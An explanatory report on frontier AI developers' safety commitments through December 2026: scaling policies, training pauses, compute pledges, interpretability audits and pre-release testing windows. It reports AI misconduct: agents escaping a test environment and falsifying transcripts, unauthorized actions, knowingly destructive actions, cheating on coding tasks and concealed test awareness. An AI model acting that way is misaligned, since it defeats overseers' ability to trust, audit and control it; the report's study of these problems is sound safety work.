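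That was on time by the policy's own standard. The security half of ASL-3 is less clear. On 14 May 2025, about a week before the activation, Anthropic changed a footnote so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. Until then, the only insiders it had exempted were those working for a state. The company argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the danger from novices, who were more likely to get help by tricking the public model. Karnofsky says that some people had thought the goal was to stop even skilled employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Anyone who had relied on that reading got less protection than they expected. Others had thought the goal was lower, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that one even without some of the measures it had worked on hardest.

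Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to the policy, and legislators in California, New York and the EU later required companies to write such documents.

The thresholds worked much worse. Anthropic had expected a model to be clearly on one side or the other, but found a wide "zone of ambiguity". By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies were complete. Karnofsky adds that more than nine months after the ASL-3 activation, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence of high risk.

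Anthropic could add safeguards as a precaution without being sure that its models were dangerous, but this uncertainty badly weakened the political part of its plan. A government has much less reason to act when a company says it can't rule out a danger than when the company can demonstrate one, and Anthropic concedes that the case for action by others was weak as a result. The political climate had also turned towards competition and growth. Anthropic now describes government involvement as a long-term project that doesn't happen by itself as models improve.

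The threshold for automated AI research had a similar problem. Until February 2026, one criterion was whether a model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model met it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" arguing that it had identified and dealt with the most pressing risks of misalignment. On 10 February Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not meet the criterion, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the criterion in version 3.0 of its policy.

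### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, explains its changes from the previous version as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party does badly by acting well alone. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

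| | Change in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Dropped | The implied promise to pause whenever Anthropic cannot keep risks acceptable |
| Dropped | Safeguards specified two levels ahead |
| Dropped | The affirmative case once a model can replace an entry-level researcher |
| Moved to advice for the whole industry | Security strong enough to stop theft by most state-backed attackers |
| Kept | The ASL-3 protections already in place |
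| Kept | An officer responsible for compliance, and channels for staff to report violations |
| Added | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models as well as public ones |
| Added | A public Roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic grades itself on |
| Added | Outside review of Risk Reports, required only in narrow circumstances |

In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic can't yet match them.

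The promise about being in the lead is in effect the fallback from the 2024 plan. It lapses once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant, and the company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the leading US companies were rarely more than a few months apart. If that is true, the promise will seldom apply for long.

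Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times, most recently in version 3.4 of July 2026. Two of the changes tightened it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, can now call for an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also added that, in cases outside the appendix, "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment". This wording does not commit the company to pausing, and Anthropic describes it as a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had stopped it from pausing.

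Anthropic narrowed one commitment, however. Version 3.0 had promised fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, but they now go to at least 200 employees. Anthropic also redefined the research threshold twice more. The threshold is now crossed if AI progress reaches about twice its earlier pace for reasons that plausibly include automated research, or if a set of models could replace the company's whole research staff at up to five times the cost. The first test would not be met if a speedup caused mostly by AI were fully offset by other causes that slowed progress.

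The Roadmap has started well. Anthropic launched its planned research projects on extreme security within weeks. It also aimed to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards that would match everything outside hackers found for rewards. In February it had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on 6 October, almost three months early. Projects usually do much worse, but Anthropic chose the goals to be achievable and judged the results itself.

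### The argument over dropping the pause

Much of Karnofsky's defence concerns the pressure the old policy put on people inside the company. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required protection against state-backed thieves, which Karnofsky saw no way to achieve in that time without slowing development drastically, perhaps for years. So finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic while doing the public little visible good. He describes feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

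This is a serious problem for any if-then commitment. The more a company would lose by keeping a promise, the stronger its motive to decide that the promise's condition hasn't been met, and under this policy Anthropic made that decision itself. Karnofsky's solution is to let a Risk Report describe a high risk without automatically stopping anything, so that the company loses less by being honest. Another would be to let somebody else decide. US agencies met far more of the deadlines that courts set than of those that Congress set, but nobody outside Anthropic had a judge's power over its policy.

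Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a simpler defence to Time magazine, saying that the company saw little sense in binding itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Karnofsky does not regard the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would stop if it could trust the others. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also rejects waiting until the critical moment to use the old escape clause. Given the ambiguous evidence, he thinks this would have alarmed nobody and taught other companies only that such promises disappear once they are inconvenient.

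Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They worried that without the promise to pause, Anthropic would be more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking that promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while a Risk Report that admits a high risk and defends going ahead will not cause the same reaction. They became more positive when they compared the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could admit that it would not pause and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

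They still criticized Anthropic for setting its own goals, judging its own progress and deciding what to redact. They said it could have made easy unconditional promises, such as a minimum budget for the Roadmap or a board vote before it deploys a very capable model. They also argued that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. Some of this has since changed slightly, and METR has reviewed part of one Risk Report, though it found the evidence far from adequate.

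The loss of trust has been more lasting. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding. In November 2026, days before the company's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The Next Web reported that the organisers cited Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitments. Critics who relied on the promise have good reason to doubt the next one, even if version 3.0 is the better policy.

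Williams and Freund also feared that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. Competitors may not have needed that excuse, since in April 2025, ten months before version 3.0, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if one of its competitors released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The honesty is useful to anyone planning around these promises, though it doesn't make a pause more likely. Governments and researchers learned in February 2026 that they couldn't count on a pause, when they might otherwise have learned it during a crisis.

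### Why pausing is hard, and the pauses of 2026

Even a company that wants to pause may find it difficult. Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, argued this in March 2023, before any of these policies existed, in *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*. Many labs planned to make their models stronger step by step, using each one to help align the next, and to stop if the next step looked too dangerous. Arnold pointed out that people debated the technical steps but mostly assumed that the labs would stop when they needed to.

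Pausing takes a lot of preparation. Someone has to notice the danger in time and have the authority to act on it. Hundreds of people who joined to build the next model have to accept other work, possibly for a long time, and those who don't can join a competitor or start one. Managers under pressure to ship have to report bad news to their superiors. An organisation that has spent years learning to move fast won't acquire these habits on the day it needs them, so Arnold wanted labs to start building them early.

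Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he didn't believe any leading company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this. Within a few months, two companies had paused some of their work, though not because of a policy threshold.

OpenAI paused first, halting its frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment, as Heath (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In late September OpenAI paused again, stopping training of its latest models after its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed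 US government sites*). OpenAI set that condition itself and would decide when it had met it. It also expected to pause again.

Anthropic's first pause covered only some of its testing and training. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also stopped the higher-risk kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for several weeks, but other training could continue.

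All three pauses came after something had gone wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, spoke to Nolan at the start of September, before OpenAI's second pause. He said that the first two pauses were a good first step but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Planners can use a pause only if they know roughly what will trigger it and how long it will last.

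*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the 30 November announcement of Anthropic's next pause. The company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this delay. Anthropic can extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others.

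Moving that many people addresses part of Arnold's problem, because staff with other work to do are less likely to resist a pause. Surprisingly, the short pause did not frighten investors, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But that was one morning, in a stock that had been trading for less than two weeks, and investors may react differently to an open-ended pause.

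Outsiders can't easily check how much the delay slowed Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one generation of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Another replied that somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and it is nearly half of the lead if the next company is three months behind.

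It is still far from the pause that many safety plans need. Amodei continues to call a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed it could be built safely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland responds for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks a pause should start as soon as possible and be used to open negotiations with China.

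How useful the pauses of 2026 are as a precedent depends largely on how long safety work needs to take. Companies have shown that they can sometimes deliver a few weeks of extra work before a new model, but none has delivered anything close to the years that safety may require.

Amodei's proposals for legislation show the same gap between what Anthropic recommends for everyone and what it does alone. He suggests requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try out a 14-day wait.

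### The White House commitments

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangers before release, to protect unreleased weights and to report publicly on what their systems could do. Nine more companies joined later.

In a 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues broke the commitments down into 30 indicators and scored all 16 companies using public evidence. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

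These numbers measure what companies have disclosed. A company can protect its model weights well without publishing how, and it may have a good reason not to publish, since the details could help someone steal them. Some of the signatories also didn't build frontier models, so they had less to protect and report. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a company did nothing, and the true rate of compliance on security is probably higher than 17%.

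The error can also go the other way, because a company can publish a good policy and ignore it. The study can't show how often that happens. It recommends that companies show how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify. The lack of evidence is itself a problem for a safety plan, because a promise that may not have been kept doesn't much help a government decide whether it needs a law on weight security.

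Vague wording made the scoring harder. A promise to invest in cybersecurity, for example, sets no minimum amount or deadline, so a company can keep it by spending almost any amount.

### The Seoul deadline

The commitments companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check. Sixteen companies, and later four more, promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to describe which risks the company would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below an intolerable level.

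METR counted twelve companies, 60% of the signatories, that had published a framework by shortly after the deadline. That is somewhat better than US agencies' record on legal deadlines, but publishing a framework is a much easier task. Elon Musk's company xAI published only a draft by the deadline, and the draft applied to future models that it wasn't yet developing. The company promised a final version within three months but took about six.

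The harder half of the promise is not to develop a model whose risks the company can't control, and a count of documents is weak evidence of whether companies will keep it. Anthropic also signed in Seoul, but its statement in version 3.0 that it can't commit to industry-wide safety standards on its own is hard to reconcile with that promise.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July to this effort over the four years. Experiments on large models need a lot of computing power, which was scarce and which the company's product teams also wanted.

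Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Fortune that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

The wording makes it hard to say when OpenAI broke the promise, if it did. At an even pace over four years, the team would have used only about 4% of the secured computing power in its first ten months, and OpenAI could have planned to provide most of it in the last year. The refused requests are stronger evidence of a broken promise than the missing 20%, because a company that meant to provide the full amount had little reason to hold back the early part. Once the team no longer existed, it could not receive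 the rest.

Several US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment, and Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that summer that the 20% had always been meant for safety work across the company, not for one team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said much the same in public. But the original announcement had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and "safety" across a company can include filtering a chatbot's answers, which OpenAI's products need anyway. Kwon didn't say how much computing power safety work had received so far.

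The promised computing power would also have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total over time. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of what it had in July 2023 is about a quarter of one percent of what it has in July 2027. Altman and Kwon both spoke of 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, without limiting this to what it had secured by 2023. Taken literally, that is a much larger promise than the first, but OpenAI can define the category of work it covers as it likes.

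## Interpretability reliable enough to clear a model by 2027

OpenAI could have kept its promise of computing power by handing over the chips, but a company can pay for research and still not get the result it promised. In April 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

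The date was urgent because of how fast Amodei expected AI to improve. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. He expected interpretability to take longer. He would bet strongly that it would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. So the full tool would probably come years after the systems it was meant to diagnose, and the 2027 goal was a more modest interim target.

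Amodei hoped governments would help close the gap. He argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that democracies could use part of that lead to work on interpretability.

The goal is loosely worded. "By 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, and "most" could mean anything above half.

### Reading a model's internals

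A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them step by step until it produces the next word. Researchers can record all of these numbers, but it is hard to know what they mean because they result from training rather than deliberate design.

In an example Amodei gives, researchers traced how a model produces the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activates its representation of Dallas, which triggers the one for Texas. The Texas representation then combines with "capital" to produce Austin. Researchers can also change a model's representations. When Anthropic strengthened a model's representation of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

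Such representations are hard to find because most individual neurons, the units in a language model that respond more or less strongly to each piece of text, seemed to respond to a jumble of unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to pick out combinations of neurons that each stand for one concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million of these in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion, in which case the 30 million were at most 3% of the total.

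Interpretability is attractive for safety because a deceptive model can tell its testers whatever they want to hear, but faking the computation behind its answers should be harder. Amodei compares questioning such a model to asking people whether they are terrorists.

An auditor needs to find only one serious problem to stop a release, but to clear a model, the auditor has to know how often the methods would miss a problem if there were one. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists questions for auditors, including whether a model has an objective it wouldn't admit to and whether its written reasoning produced its answer. Steinhardt's research group, Transluce, wants to train an AI system to answer such questions in a way people can justifiably trust. In July 2026 this was still a research plan.

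### A plan that relies on audits

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a strategy for the first AI systems that match human experts in some important fields. It assumes that nobody will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given attempt will work. Developers should instead get good at noticing failures and trying again, much as bumpers in a bowling alley keep a badly aimed ball out of the gutter. The plan has seven steps:

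1. Start with a pretrained model, which can predict text but isn't yet an assistant.
2. Fine-tune it to be helpful, harmless and honest.
3. Audit it several times during this process, using many methods in parallel, including interpretability.
4. If an audit turns up a warning sign, quickly look for the approximate cause.
5. Rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again, using what the audit taught.
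6. Repeat until the model appears to be well aligned, or change plans if the attempts keep failing in the same way.
7. Release the model inside and outside the company, keep monitoring it, and return to step 4 if serious warning signs appear.

Anthropic had already done this on a small scale. Tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed that the model was cheating on coding tasks, and the company partly fixed the problem by adjusting the fine-tuning.

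The plan rests on two guesses: that the loop will end after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model that gets through it is very likely to be aligned. How safe the second guess is depends on how often training goes wrong as well as how often audits miss problems. The table below uses invented numbers to show the chance that the model that finally passes is dangerous. It assumes that the developer retrains until a model passes and that the audit never raises a false alarm.

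| Training attempts that produce a dangerous model | Audit catches 90% | Audit catches 99% | Audit catches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 47% | 8% | 0.9% |

An audit that catches 90% of dangerous models is very useful if alignment usually works, but if alignment usually fails, a model that passes is still about as likely to be dangerous as safe.

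The true figures would probably be worse, because each round of retraining selects for models that get past that particular set of tests. Anthropic thinks that a full set of excellent tests might remain reliable through thousands of rounds, but that two or three tests could fail after only a handful. It expects about half a dozen different methods to catch any dangerous model of this generation. If six methods each caught half of the dangerous models and their failures were independent, together they would miss only 1.6%. But the failures may not be independent, because a model that can detect when it is being tested could use this to defeat several methods.

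Slow audits cause a different problem. The plan in *Putting up Bumpers* works only if competitors and regulators leave developers enough time, as the essay acknowledges. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic warned that applying interpretability to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before its first release. It also said that the officer in charge of its scaling policy could, and usually would, allow temporary use of a new model inside the company before its audit was complete. The essay focuses mainly on models that sabotage safety research inside the company, and early internal use would give a model the chance to do this before the audit could reveal the danger.

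Interpretability is only one of the plan's bumpers, so it isn't a critical assumption. Audits of some kind, finished on time, are.

### Finding a planted problem

The first major trial of such an audit took place before Amodei wrote his essay. A "red team" at Anthropic deliberately gave a model an alignment problem, and several "blue teams" had to identify it. Amodei reports that multiple blue teams succeeded and that some of them found interpretability tools useful.

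According to *Putting up Bumpers*, several independent methods used in a trial revealed important facts that ordinary behavioural testing would not easily have shown. One method used sparse autoencoders. Another, much simpler, prompted the model to speak as someone other than the usual assistant. The essay calls the trial's conditions "relatively favorable".

The teams knew something was wrong and had to work out what, while a real auditor deciding whether a model can be released doesn't know whether anything is wrong at all. The trial also used a single model with a planted problem, so it couldn't measure reliability, meaning how often auditors would miss problems or accuse a harmless model. It did show that detection is possible, which is the premise the bumpers plan most needs.

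It isn't clear whether the trial makes interpretability look better or worse than it is. A commenter on a later essay noted that simple questioning may have worked so well because nobody had tried very hard to make the planted model sound innocent. Companies work hard to make their products sound friendly, so a commercial model's internals could be a much better guide than what it says.

Researchers have since automated much of the work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate rebuild. AI agents with this tool did better than agents without it at investigating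 a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made it misaligned. But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods.

### Internal evidence in the system cards of 2026

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards now regularly include evidence from inside the model, and much of it concerns whether the model detects that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it has detected the test may behave differently afterwards.

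During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool found cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that researchers looked for this unspoken awareness in the model's activations, then suppressed it to see whether the model's behaviour changed. This is a good use of interpretability, because questioning the model could not do the same.

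The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 used evidence from the model's internals to interpret bad behaviour that testers had already seen. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic said its analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic released the model despite this finding.

In the behavioural audit reported in the November card for Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains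 that the card hardly estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers know that over two-fifths of the audit may be unrepresentative, but not whether the model would behave worse outside it.

Anthropic has also raised its overall estimate of the risk. In February 2026 it believed that its alignment assessments and monitoring were good enough to show that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. By September, its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic learned something about its models' alignment from those incidents that it had not learned from the earlier assessments.

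When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026, the outside investigators had no evidence from inside the models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and relied on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only in small ways. It could not query the main model involved. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. Henry blames this partly on immature tools and partly on nobody having used them.

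### The argument that interpretability won't be reliable

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the founders of the field, replied to Amodei within weeks. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he says he used to see interpretability as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, perhaps the only one. He now thinks that view holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Its methods make errors, and researchers have no ground truth to check them against. Most importantly, the methods can't prove that something is absent, so an auditor who finds no sign of deception may have missed it.

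Nanda asked whether researchers would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to rule out deception. A commenter suggested that if they understood 99.9%, they could run only that part and leave out anything that might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that no explanation so far had covered more than about 20–50% of the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. Nanda was doubtful even about the 99.9%, because the understood part might consist of a huge number of small rules that each make sense, and nobody knows what they could do in combination.

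Nanda and Amodei disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Nanda's claim is about superintelligent systems, and by high reliability he means roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Amodei's goal for 2027 is to detect most problems, which Nanda could accept as achievable. Nanda wants interpretability to be one of several safeguards, useful because it is likely to fail in different ways from the others. He admits he can't predict what thousands of AI systems doing interpretability research might achieve.

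In 2025 Nanda thought that monitoring a model's written reasoning was an easier way to make progress. A commenter who works on AI control, which tries to keep even misaligned models from doing harm, thought that future models might well reason in ways nobody could read. Later evidence supports the commenter. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Interpretability is therefore more necessary than it was in 2025, although the greater need does not make it more accurate.

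Both companies' research teams have lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving practical safety problems directly. It said that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents working through long tasks. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". On 3 December 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had mainly worked towards a full understanding of neural networks but now prioritises research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

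This probably makes the 2027 goal easier to reach. An auditor can find most of a model's problems without understanding everything in it, and a team that works on real incidents will learn sooner which tools fail.

### The return of the neuron

The most encouraging results of late 2026 challenge the belief that individual neurons mix too many functions to be interpreted. Early that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can describe a model's computations as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and finds that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open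 model, Qwen3-32B, have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

The two figures come from different models and different tools, and Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job. A follow-up by Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could tell text that makes the neuron fire from random text 95% of the time. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description, the simulation reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. The study also found that some neurons do more than one job.

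Anthropic's research fellows reached a similar conclusion in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examine both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fires for seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. Its output shows the connection, since it contributes "John" to both answers (the program is called John the Ripper). In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

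These results are still controversial, according to The Information, and they concern the parts of a model more than its intentions. If 3% of the neurons in a million-neuron model remain unexplained, that is 30,000 neurons. Deception could also be spread over neurons that each look harmless, as Nanda feared. Results from practical tests have been mixed so far. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into open models, but that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

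### The goal in December 2026

Interpretability already provides useful evidence. Researchers have used it to show that some models knew they were being tested but didn't say so, and to help explain why models misbehaved. It can't yet clear a model, because nobody knows how many dangerous models would pass.

Anthropic's progress on a smaller, earlier goal gives some idea of how the larger one is going. By 1 October 2026, Anthropic aimed to use interpretability in its alignment assessments in a way that added meaningful information beyond behavioural tests, and to test its safety arguments thoroughly against deliberately misaligned models. It had only moderate confidence in the interpretability part. On 19 October it reported that all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence of this kind, but that it had tested its arguments less extensively than intended. It then retired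 the goal. The current roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) has no dated goal for interpretability, although it says that AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and that the company expects to carry out systematic alignment audits consistently by then.

The smaller goal was therefore delivered in a weakened form. The 2027 goal has not yet been met. If "by 2027" meant before the year begins, Anthropic has less than four weeks left and will almost certainly miss it. If it meant by the end of the year, success is possible, but the most likely outcome is another weakened delivery, in which the tools are better but no one will know how often they miss problems.

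A good test in 2027 would give auditors a large set of models, some with planted problems of many kinds and some with none, without telling them which were which. The people planting the problems should know the auditors' methods and try to defeat them. Some auditors should work without access to the models' internals, to show how much interpretability adds, and none should get more time than a real release allows.

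The number of models needed depends on what share of problems the audit is claimed to catch. An audit that catches only half of all problems would find five out of five about 3% of the time, so a perfect score on five would be decent evidence that an audit catches most problems. To show with similar confidence that it catches 90%, auditors would need to find 29 in a row. For 99% they would need 299, and for Nanda's 99.9% about 3,000. Even then, the result would apply only to problems like the planted ones. *Putting up Bumpers* concedes that a red team's failure to beat the tests is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in so many ways.

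A result at the 90% level, with few false alarms and in the time available before release, would fairly count as meeting Amodei's goal. As the table above shows, whether it would justify releasing a model depends on how often alignment training fails, which nobody has measured either.

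## Days allowed for outside testing before release

Outside testers have had between three working days and about four weeks to test models before release. Most of these testers are government institutes and non-profits, and the developer decides who gets access to a new model, which version they test and for how long. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, outsiders can confirm a company's own results, check them by independent methods and add expertise. Developers still do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house, though outside testers' results also contributed to its decision to launch. If a safety plan relies on outside audits, the auditors have to finish before the developer decides whether to launch.

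### The windows so far

Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the testing times that developers and testers have made public. Claude Opus 4.6, which is also on the list, did the research. Chen spot-checked and corrected it, so some entries may still contain mistakes. The last row below comes from METR (2026).

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time disclosed |
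|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
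| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

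The norm is at least 20 business days, or four calendar weeks. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, describes that much time as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, describes it as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

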